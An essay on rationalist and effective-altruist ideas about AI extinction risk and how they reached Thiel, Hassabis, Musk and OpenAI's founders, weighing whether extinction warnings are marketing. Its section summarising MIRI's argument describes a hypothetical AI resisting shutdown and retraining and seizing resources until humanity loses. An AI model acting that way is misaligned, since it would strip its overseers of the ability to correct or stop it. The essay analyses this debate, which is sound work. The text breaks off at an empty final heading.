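# Rationalist ideas among Silicon Valley's AI leaders, and whether warnings of extinction are marketing

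## What the rationalists believe about AI, and what "marketing" could mean

The rationalist community is a 21st-century movement, strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, that grew up around the blogs LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. The name has no connection with the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. Its members want to reason better than people usually do. They study the errors that psychologists have found in human judgement, treat beliefs as probabilities to revise when evidence arrives, and try to live by what they conclude. They have been concerned from the beginning with the chance that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, will end humanity. Some of the people who now fund and run AI companies have met the rationalists, paid for their work or borrowed their ideas. When they warn that AI could kill everyone, people often reply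 that the warning is marketing.

### The movement and its institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the movement's central figure, left school in the eighth grade and taught himself. In 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the founders' goal was to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system would not share human values unless someone worked out how to make it do so. The institute turned to that problem, which researchers now call alignment. By 2020 its leaders had grown pessimistic that anyone would solve it in time, and today they campaign for a halt to AI development.

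The wider movement came out of Yudkowsky's writing. From 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson wrote a blog called Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts there became the basis for the new community site in February 2009. A quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong users surveyed in 2013 had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. That same year many core members drifted away from the site, and much of the community's attention moved to Slate Star Codex, a new blog by the LessWrong contributor Scott Alexander. He has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021.

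Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement with many of the same people. Its adherents try to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and they direct their giving to global health, animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival. Of the effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but that share fell to 8.2% by 2020. In a 2016 survey, only about a fifth of LessWrong users called themselves effective altruists. The overlap in funding is greater. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that shares EA's aims, had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Some critics treat the two movements as parts of a single bundle of seven ideologies, which they call TESCREAL.

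### The extinction argument

MIRI's *The Problem*, posted in February 2025, is the fullest short statement of the argument. In its account, AI companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a person can do, and human ability is not a natural stopping point, since computers kept improving at chess and Go after they passed the best human players. A system that can carry out long and difficult projects must hold on to an objective and work around obstacles. Rather than program that objective directly, developers train a neural network until its behaviour looks right, but many different goals, including ones nobody intended, could produce the same behaviour. Whatever the goal, the system will achieve less of it if people switch it off or retrain it, so a capable enough system will resist both. It will also do better with more energy, material and control, which humans need too. Humans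 would then lose, much as a chess player loses to a program, and would die because the system had other uses for the planet, not because it hated them.

People who accept the outline disagree widely about how likely extinction is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance above 90% if governments do not step in. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, has suggested 10% within twenty years at one time and more than 50% at another. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary from the research group AI Impacts, describes a version of the argument as "suggestive but not watertight". People also disagree about remedies. MIRI wants an international ban, with monitored computing hardware and the means to shut projects down. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, described a rival camp of incrementalists, who would rather keep on good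 terms with industry, academia and government. So a company head who talks of a 10% risk and keeps building AI may be sincere and still hold very different views from Yudkowsky's.

### How the warning reached the public

For years the argument circulated mainly on blogs and at small conferences. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in an academic book, *Superintelligence*, which drew on Yudkowsky's work and reached readers well outside the movement.

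After the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Its concerns included propaganda and lost jobs as well as extinction.

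Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading companies among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers kept the text short on purpose. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns, and that the organisers wanted them to see how many others shared those concerns.

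The two documents asked for different things, though commentators often conflate them. Executives of the major AI companies had not signed the March letter, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). That letter would have stopped their most important work for half a year. The May statement committed its signatories to nothing in particular, so a company head's signature on it is weak evidence of what they would give up.

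Yudkowsky thought both too mild. In *Time* magazine that spring, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. He and Soares made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller.

### Four grades of tie

When a report says that some billionaire "has links to the rationalists", it could mean any of four grades of link. *Acquaintance* means the person has met rationalists, read them or attended their events. *Money* means the person has funded them or taken money from them. *Adopted belief* means the person has come to think, at least partly through them, that AI could well cause human extinction. *Changed conduct* means the person has acted differently because of that belief, whether or not in the way the rationalists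 would have advised.

An AI leader's acquaintance with rationalists proves little about what he believes. On the website for their book, under the question *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall speaking to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and telling them that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also recall advising Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against pushing to build ever larger models. All three men went ahead. This is only one side's recollection, but it hardly flatters Yudkowsky and Soares, who persuaded nobody. It also leaves open what the three men believed. Someone who hears the extinction argument may reject it, ignore it, or accept it and decide that he should build the technology first and more carefully than his rivals would.

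Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations", and it explained the decision at length. It had asked four technical advisors, including Amodei, Christopher Olah (later a co-founder of Anthropic with Amodei) and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to help review five of MIRI's recent results. It also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed output was roughly what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year, but gave the smaller sum because its own assessment might be wrong, MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail, and MIRI's staff had put a lot of time into the review.

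The grantmaker considered AI risk an outstanding cause, and the grant reflects that priority. But the grant isn't evidence that it agreed with MIRI, whose estimate of the odds of catastrophe struck the reviewers as unusually high. Other donors' reasons are harder to determine because few publish them. The date of a gift also matters, because the Singularity Institute meant to speed AI up in its first years. The annual Singularity Summit, which the institute co-founded in 2006, covered robotics, regenerative medicine and brain-computer interfaces as well as AI, so a person could fund it or speak at it with no interest in extinction.

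The inference is just as weak in the other direction. In 1965, decades before LessWrong existed, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. A person who fears superintelligence may have got the idea from Good, Bostrom, science fiction or laboratory work. Showing that they adopted the belief from the rationalists requires separate evidence, such as a statement of where the idea came from. Showing that the belief changed their conduct also requires evidence of a decision they would probably have made differently without it.

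### Four meanings of "marketing"

The charge that warnings of extinction are marketing is almost as old as ChatGPT. In March 2023 Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for a chief executive like Altman because it made AI sound so powerful. The charge became prominent again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he insisted his fears were no "marketing stunt". People who make the charge mean at least one of four claims, which they often do not separate.

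In one sense of "marketing", the speaker does not believe the warning. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff came close to this charge when he called the May 2023 statement "a form of bluffing". But he also told Popular Science, for its article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, that the signatories "mean well. Most of them." People may bluff and still mean well, but the two remarks are in tension.

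A different accusation is promotional motive, meaning that the speaker believes the warning and voices it to sell something. The speaker may want to sell a chatbot or shares in a company, or to gain a say over the law. Marx (2026) alleges a financial motive, arguing that the big AI companies encourage fear of a catastrophe because they make money from it. In 2023 the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the campaign about AI's dangers might be connected with executives' calls for regulation, and the Los Angeles Times recalled that Facebook had earlier asked for rules and then got to take part when legislators wrote them.

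Some critics point to the promotional effect of the warnings, which make the product look powerful whatever the speaker's reason for giving them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction can double as an advertisement for the technology's power. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, links the warnings to investors, for whom a machine able to destroy everybody is also worth a vast share of society's resources. Claims about these effects have to be tested against sales figures and funding rounds rather than anyone's private thoughts.

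Calling the warnings marketing can also mean that they are false and the danger is not real. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of the AI industry, dismissed Coxon's scenario as fantasy in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. But he did not call Coxon a liar. He defended him against personal attacks and valued the resignation posts for showing what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think. It also matters which warning is said to be false, because Marcus denies in his title that AI will kill everyone by 2030, whereas the 2023 statement set no date and described only a risk.

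Arguments go wrong when people treat these claims as one. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, complains within a few paragraphs that the predictions lack evidence, that they are self-promotion, and that they win companies free publicity. These complaints may all be true, but someone can also make a prediction without evidence and lose business by making it.

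A warning can be insincere, intended as promotion, effective as promotion, or false, and each of these can occur without the others. Suppose a mountain guide who sells trips up a peak tells clients that its north slope could avalanche at any moment. If he privately thinks the slope is safe and warns them only to satisfy his insurer, but the clients stay away and the slope is in fact about to avalanche, the warning is only insincere. If he believes in the danger and plays it up to attract thrill-seekers, but none are tempted and he is right about the snow, only his motive is promotional. If he warns purely from duty and is right, but the warning attracts thrill-seekers, only its effect is promotional. If he warns from duty and loses customers, but has misread a stable slope, the warning is only false. In all four cases, his reasons for giving the warning have no effect on whether the slope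 avalanches.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point on the If Anyone Builds It website. They argue that whether executives profit from talk of danger may help people decide how far to trust them, but cannot show how a superintelligence would behave. They are right about the logic, but motive matters more than they allow to readers who cannot judge the technical argument and have to rely on experts. The 2023 statement was aimed at such readers and showed them how many eminent people were worried. If some of the signatories turned out not to believe what they signed, the danger would be no smaller, but these readers would have less reason to believe in it. They would have to rely more on signatories with less to gain, such as Hinton, who had left Google that spring so that he could speak freely.

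## Peter Thiel's support for the rationalists and his later break with them

Peter Thiel was one of the first rich people to back Yudkowsky. He had co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, and he was the first outside investor in Facebook. He gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million and funded its annual conference, where one of DeepMind's founders went looking for him in 2010. Thiel now tells audiences that Yudkowsky and people like him are helping the Antichrist come to power.

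### Gifts to the Singularity Institute

Thiel became a donor while Tyler Emerson was the institute's executive director, between 2004 and 2009. In those years, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute also moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and started the Singularity Summit. Thiel's first gifts came before LessWrong existed, so he was backing Yudkowsky's institute before the rationalist movement formed around it.

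In February 2006 Thiel offered $100,000 to match other people's donations to the institute, and in May 2007 he put up half of a $400,000 matching fund. The Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a short secondary profile, gives both dates and says he joined the institute's advisory board. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated on 30 April 2026, is a better source for the total and credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. The two dated gifts make up less than a fifth of that sum, and the list gives no years for the rest.

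Thiel's foundation ranks fifth among the donors on the list, almost level with Jaan Tallinn, who gave $1,631,447. Open Philanthropy has given nearly ten times as much, but it made the hesitant grant described above in 2016. Thiel made his first matching offer a decade earlier, when few other wealthy people had heard of the work he was funding.

### What Thiel wanted from the institute

By 2006 the institute had turned to the alignment problem, so Thiel was funding an organisation that worked on the dangers of AI. His public statements suggest that he was more interested in the technology arriving at all.

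The Singularity Summit took its name from the idea that machines smarter than people will improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Thiel took part in the first Summit, at Stanford in May 2006. In September 2007 he opened the second with a party for perhaps 100 guests at his San Francisco townhouse, as the interviewer recalls in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He also attended the 2011 Summit in New York. The institute sold the event to Singularity University after the 2012 meeting.

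Thiel's clearest statement from those years is a talk at the 2009 Summit. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for The Economist's magazine 1843, summarises him as saying that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear for the future. He worried more that the Singularity would take too long to come, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. A person could rank extinction second and still take it seriously, but this is an odd ranking for anyone who had absorbed Yudkowsky's argument that an early Singularity is the thing most likely to kill everybody.

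A speaker's biography published by SMU, a university in Dallas, lists the Singularity Institute among the causes Thiel supports, along with longevity research and seasteading (building settlements at sea). It says he funds the institute's "artificial intelligence research" and doesn't mention safety. One line in a speaker's biography is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the 2009 talk.

The institute could attract such a donor because its conference appealed to both hopes and fears. Hodson notes that talks at the 2010 Summit had titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". Thiel could have agreed with most of what he heard over the two days and left wanting superintelligence sooner. He most likely gave because he wanted rapid technical change and valued the institute as one of the few places where people took it seriously.

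### How DeepMind's founders reached him

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist and former video-game designer from London, spoke at the Summit in San Francisco about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A small blue logo on his first slide was the first public sign of DeepMind, which he officially founded that November with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

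Hodson calls the lecture an "alibi". In his account, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit because he wanted one minute with Thiel, who funded it. Hassabis declined to be interviewed, and Hodson relied on 25 other sources, most of them anonymous. But Business Insider relays a similar story that Hassabis told The New York Times. He said he had prepared for the meeting for a year and had decided to open with chess because he knew Thiel loved the game. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel was intrigued enough to meet him, Legg and Suleyman the next day. Hassabis may have spent the year both seeking an invitation, as Hodson says, and preparing for the meeting.

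Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis and Thiel for his biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, gives a different account. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that the decisive backer was Luke Nosek, an early PayPal colleague of Thiel's and a partner in Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Nosek had pushed the firm to invest in the rocket company SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. Thiel also saw promise in Hassabis but kept him "at arm's length". Other partners balked at a company that meant to stay in London, and Nosek overcame their objections by offering to fly there for board meetings.

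The accounts nearly agree on the amount invested. Hodson reports that Thiel put in £1.4 million of a £2 million round. Business Insider gives about $2.25 million, roughly the same amount at the time's exchange rate. Mallaby gives $2 million, for half of the company. The accounts differ more over who made the decision. Hodson and Business Insider present the investment as Thiel's own, whereas Mallaby says the firm avoided deciding by vote and let a partner with enough conviction go ahead. If Mallaby is right, this investment, which came out of the rationalists' early circle, resulted more from Nosek's enthusiasm than from any belief of Thiel's.

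Nobody in these accounts gives the risk of extinction as a reason to invest. Thiel told Mallaby that founders with a mission tend to have one company in them, and that for Hassabis it was the one that would build AGI. Venture capitalists prize such founders because they will not give up. In the later rounds, as the sums grew, Nosek's partners asked what product DeepMind would sell, which exasperated Hassabis, who expected AGI to transform every product. According to Mallaby, Founders Fund pulled out of leading the third round at the last minute but still invested some money. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the biography, Thiel himself had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for that date. Both accounts could be true if the firm invested a smaller amount after Thiel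 had lost interest.

Tallinn also invested later. In a comment on the LessWrong post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn says his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Musk also held a stake.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million, and Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%. At that rate, an initial investment of $2.25 million would have paid out around $115 million, about seventy times the total that Thiel's foundation gave to MIRI.

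The Singularity Summit probably helped DeepMind come into being. In 2010 hardly anyone would fund a company whose stated aim was AGI. Mallaby recalls that AI could not yet recognise a photograph of a cat. Apart from Founders Fund, the closest Hassabis had come to finding a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw AGI as a search for "God's algorithm". The summit let Hassabis speak at an event where his ambition was respectable, and its funder, Peter Thiel, had the money to invest. Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere, but he had few obvious alternatives.

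DeepMind's founders did not necessarily get their ideas from the rationalists. Mallaby writes, in a passage that the *Book review* quotes, that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". He went to their conference to meet an investor. The network provided an introduction, which worked just as well for someone outside the movement.

### From donor to adversary

MIRI lists Thiel's foundation among its past contributors, a category for donors who have given less than $500 in the previous five years, so his support had ended by the spring of 2021. The donor list does not include a reason for the end of his gifts. Thiel's public attacks on Yudkowsky as an ally of the Antichrist date from 2025, so he may have lost interest long before he became hostile.

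In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure who in Christian prophecy deceives and rules the world before Christ returns. The Washington Post obtained recordings, and his remarks became national news in October. He argued that this century's Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", whereas people in an earlier century might have imagined an evil scientist. In the second lecture, as quoted in Reason (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

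Some coverage blurred the distinction between the Antichrist and a legionnaire, who is only a foot soldier. The headline of Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* presents Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist. Fortune (2026) also quotes Thiel as saying of the Antichrist, "It's someone like Greta", and pairing her with Yudkowsky. Thiel has since made clear that he thinks the legionnaires do not know whom they serve.

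He set out the argument at greater length in two essays written with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative religious journal. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the second, published in summer 2026. Thiel and Wolfe draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist wins over the world as a humanitarian promising peace. In their modern version, he speaks of safety and ethics and uses the fear of catastrophe to justify a worldwide system of control. In their account, people who campaign for treaties and a halt to AI are building that system for him, however good their intentions.

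The argument describes part of MIRI's programme fairly, since MIRI does want an enforced international ban and a government could abuse the powers needed to enforce it. But the ban would cover the development of advanced AI, which is much narrower than all science. The argument also doesn't address the reasoning about superintelligence, because a worldwide ban might lead to tyranny and superintelligence might still kill everyone without one.

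Thiel has become blunter during 2026, while taking the lectures to Paris, Rome and Nashville. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, he said that Pope Leo XIV, who wants governments to regulate AI, was unwittingly a "Chinese communist agent" (Walters 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, CNN). In Nashville that autumn, he said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", according to recordings obtained by Politico (Tuddenham 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). Tuddenham contrasts Thiel with the heads of the AI companies. In September, Amodei had called on the industry to slow the pace at which its models gain new abilities, and Altman and Musk had backed him.

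Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's theology is convenient for him, since Palantir depends on light regulation of surveillance technology and his Antichrist closely resembles the people who would regulate it. But Lichtenberg does not conclude that the theology is fake. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow traces Thiel's interest back decades, to when an Austrian scholar introduced him to Carl Schmitt's writing on the force that holds the Antichrist back. Critics suspect people who warn of extinction of serving their own interests, and the same suspicion applies to Thiel, who attacks those people, though he may both believe what he says and profit from it.

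### Influence without the belief

Thiel clearly had two of the four grades of tie, acquaintance and money. He sat on the institute's advisory board, hosted the Summit's guests at his house and was for years one of the institute's main backers. There is no good evidence that he adopted the rationalists' beliefs. His 2009 talk counts against it, since he feared then that the technology would come too slowly. His later attacks are consistent with that talk, since he now fears that someone will stop the technology. The institute has changed at least as much as he has, from running conferences on the Singularity to campaigning for a halt. "Break" may be too strong a word, because Thiel and the movement wanted different things from the start.

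Thiel's ties to the rationalists led him to invest in Hassabis's company, which became one of the leaders in AI. Without the Summit, he might never have met Hassabis. But he did not need to accept the extinction argument to invest, and critics are wrong to infer from his donations to MIRI that rationalist fears drove his investments.

Thiel's opposition to warnings of extinction is also some evidence against the theory that they are marketing. He has invested in AI for years, so he would have some reason to leave the warnings alone if they mainly made the technology look valuable. Instead he has toured four cities denouncing the people who give them, apparently because he expects the warnings to bring regulation. But he could be wrong about that, or the warnings could help one AI company while hurting investors with other holdings.

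Thiel does accuse some people of a promotional motive, but they are politicians and clergy. In Nashville he said that Barack Obama and the pope had taken up AI because opposing it is popular. He called people who work on AI "brainwashed", which implies that they believe what they say. He can also use the word to avoid answering their arguments, so it is hardly neutral testimony. Still, as a hostile critic who once funded Yudkowsky's institute, he could easily have called their fear a sales pitch instead.

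## Elon Musk and the ideas behind his warnings

Elon Musk worked with Thiel at PayPal before he built up SpaceX and Tesla. Unlike Thiel, he came to believe that AI could destroy humanity, and he has said so in public since 2014. He also helped found OpenAI and started xAI, both frontier AI companies. In 2026 he told a jury that fear had led him to create OpenAI. His lawsuit against the company revealed several years of private emails, which are better evidence than his testimony because he and his correspondents wrote most of them before they fell out.

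### Where the concern came from

Musk's worry about AI goes back at least to 2012, when he met Demis Hassabis. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk told Hassabis in the SpaceX factory canteen that he wanted to settle Mars so that human consciousness would survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might surpass people and decide to get rid of them. Musk sat in silence for almost a minute. He decided that Hassabis could be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

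So the idea reached Musk through the head of an AI company who had gone to the rationalists' conference to find an investor and never belonged to their movement. Musk was also easy to persuade, because he was already spending much of his fortune on guarding against the end of civilisation, and AI was another possible cause.

His friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, frightened him in a different way. By Musk's account, Page hoped to create a digital superintelligence and called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humans above that of machines. The New York Times reconstructed the argument, which took place at a birthday party for Musk in California wine country. Page imagined many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best one winning, and Musk answered that humanity would then be doomed. When Google set out to buy DeepMind, Isaacson reports, Musk told Hassabis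 that Page should not control the future of AI. Musk and Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the sale, but it went through.

Rationalist ideas reached Musk mainly through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which drew on Yudkowsky's work. In August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He had known Hassabis for two years by then, so the book probably gave him arguments for a fear he already had. He also had some direct contact with the movement. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares recall warning him against founding OpenAI.

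A better-documented contact came on 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch. An acquaintance, whose name is redacted in the published emails, sent Musk a Slate Star Codex post and asked for his counter-arguments. In the post, Scott Alexander argued that a laboratory that gave its research away could make AI more dangerous. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the post was concerned with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. He wrote that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI, though sharing everything was still useful for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The founders had accepted part of a rationalist's argument, but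 they took it as a reason to be more secretive later, not to hold back from building AGI.

People who want to tie Musk to the rationalists often cite his joke about Roko's basilisk, which shows that he knew some LessWrong lore but not that he believed the story. A LessWrong user posted the thought experiment in 2010. It describes a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. In 2018 the gossip column Page Six reported that Musk had got to know the musician Grimes after he thought of a pun on "rococo" and found that she had made it first. By then he had been warning about AI for four years.

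### Warnings from a man with little AI to sell

Musk gave his best-known warning in October 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He had no AI company at the time. He had held shares in DeepMind and a smaller start-up, Vicarious, and had said on television that he bought them to watch the technology, not for the return. Tesla was working on driver assistance, but the warning seems unlikely to have helped sell it.

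Mark Zuckerberg, who had recently set up an AI laboratory at Facebook, did not want Musk's warnings to give lawmakers the idea that companies like his would hurt the world by pushing into AI. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the technology reporter Cade Metz describes a dinner in November 2014 at Zuckerberg's home in Palo Alto, where Zuckerberg, Yann LeCun, the head of the laboratory, and other colleagues tried to convince Musk that he was wrong. Musk was not persuaded. LeCun remembers him saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

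LeCun has spent years ridiculing the extinction argument, so he had no motive to make Musk look sincere. The dinner also shows that in 2014 the head of a large technology company expected such warnings to hurt the industry. Warnings that were bad for Facebook then could still have become useful to a start-up later.

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded and that later organised the pause letter. The gift followed the institute's conference in Puerto Rico, which Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom, Sutskever and Yudkowsky attended. That summer the institute announced grants to 37 research teams, including one at MIRI. Musk therefore funded some rationalist research indirectly, but most of the money went to academics.

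### The emails that founded OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought it almost certainly was not. If AI was coming anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" within Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. He said they would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

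Altman's short message already mentions both danger and rivalry. People don't advertise a technology by writing privately about stopping it, so the email is good evidence that Altman took the danger seriously, or at least knew that Musk did. He was also courting Musk, a rich man whose fears were publicly known, and a proposal that began with those fears was likely to please him.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. Altman also wanted to hold back a letter calling for regulation until the project was under way, then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed. A critic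 could see this as a company preparing to shape its own regulation. Altman's explanation was that more people would sign once the letter was out. Musk replied "Agree on all" on the night of 24 June.

That date casts doubt on the story Musk likes to tell, that Page's insult led to OpenAI. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, but The New York Times places it at Musk's 44th birthday party in the summer of 2015, and he turned 44 on 28 June. If the newspaper is right, Musk had accepted Altman's plan before Page called him a specieist. The two men may well have argued more than once, and Musk had distrusted Page since at least the sale of DeepMind. But OpenAI's origin was probably more complicated than a single insult.

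By November the founders were working on the details. Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied about corporate structure, saying that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. Two days later he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually contributed about $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

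OpenAI's founders used its concern for humanity to recruit researchers from the first day. Musk drafted a version of the launch announcement's opening paragraph and told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On launch day, Altman reported that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers to the new staff, who were cheerfully saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. This does not show that the concern was false, because researchers had to give up higher pay to join, and a mission the founders had plainly invented would have been unlikely to persuade them.

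### From danger to control

In his emails, Musk wrote much more about who will own AI than about machines escaping human control. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, when a reporter asked for his reaction to Zuckerberg calling his fears "hysterical", he told his aide that AI's power must be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". He added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He was preparing an answer for the press, so he had his image in mind, but he had raised the same concern in his private message about DeepMind.

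In 2017 the founders realised that they would need far more computing power than donations could buy. They agreed with Musk that a for-profit company was the next step, but fought over who would run it. OpenAI (2024) published many of the messages as part of its defence, and picked ones that hurt Musk. In an exchange on 4 September, Brockman and Musk's associate Shivon Zilis discuss his demand for 50 to 60% of the shares, on which he sounded "fairly non-negotiable". On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected this to "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members and his influence fell to about a quarter. OpenAI also says, though no email from Musk confirms it, that he told the others on a call that he did not care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

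On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a long message with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had swayed their decisions. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

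In this exchange, the writers were talking to each other when they expected to lose their partners, and they treated AGI as something that could decide who ruled the world. They hardly sound like people who had made up the danger to impress customers. Yet the same message shows that money and ambition affected the decisions of people who believed the danger was real.

Musk's wish for control is consistent with sincere concern about the danger. Someone who thinks the first owner of AGI will rule the world has a reason to want to be that owner, or to keep a rival from becoming it. But his next steps suggest that competition with Google mattered at least as much to him as safety. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he endorsed a proposal to attach it to Tesla, whose revenue could pay for the research. Sutskever and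 Brockman had already objected in 2017 that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest return it could get, which did not fit OpenAI's mission.

In his reply to Musk that January, Brockman made the plainest private statement about extinction in the published emails. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and he said they should be unwilling to destroy the world in a race to the finish. The same passage begins, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." Brockman evidently believed in the danger and also saw that a reputation for caring about it could help OpenAI.

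Musk left the board in February. By December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%", and said that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. The next year OpenAI set up a company with capped returns for investors. OpenAI says it offered him shares several times and he declined them, which counts against the idea that he was mainly after money. But in October 2022 he did complain to Altman about money, saying he was "disturbed" that OpenAI was worth $20 billion when he had provided most of its early funding. He called this "a bait and switch".

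### Extinction in court

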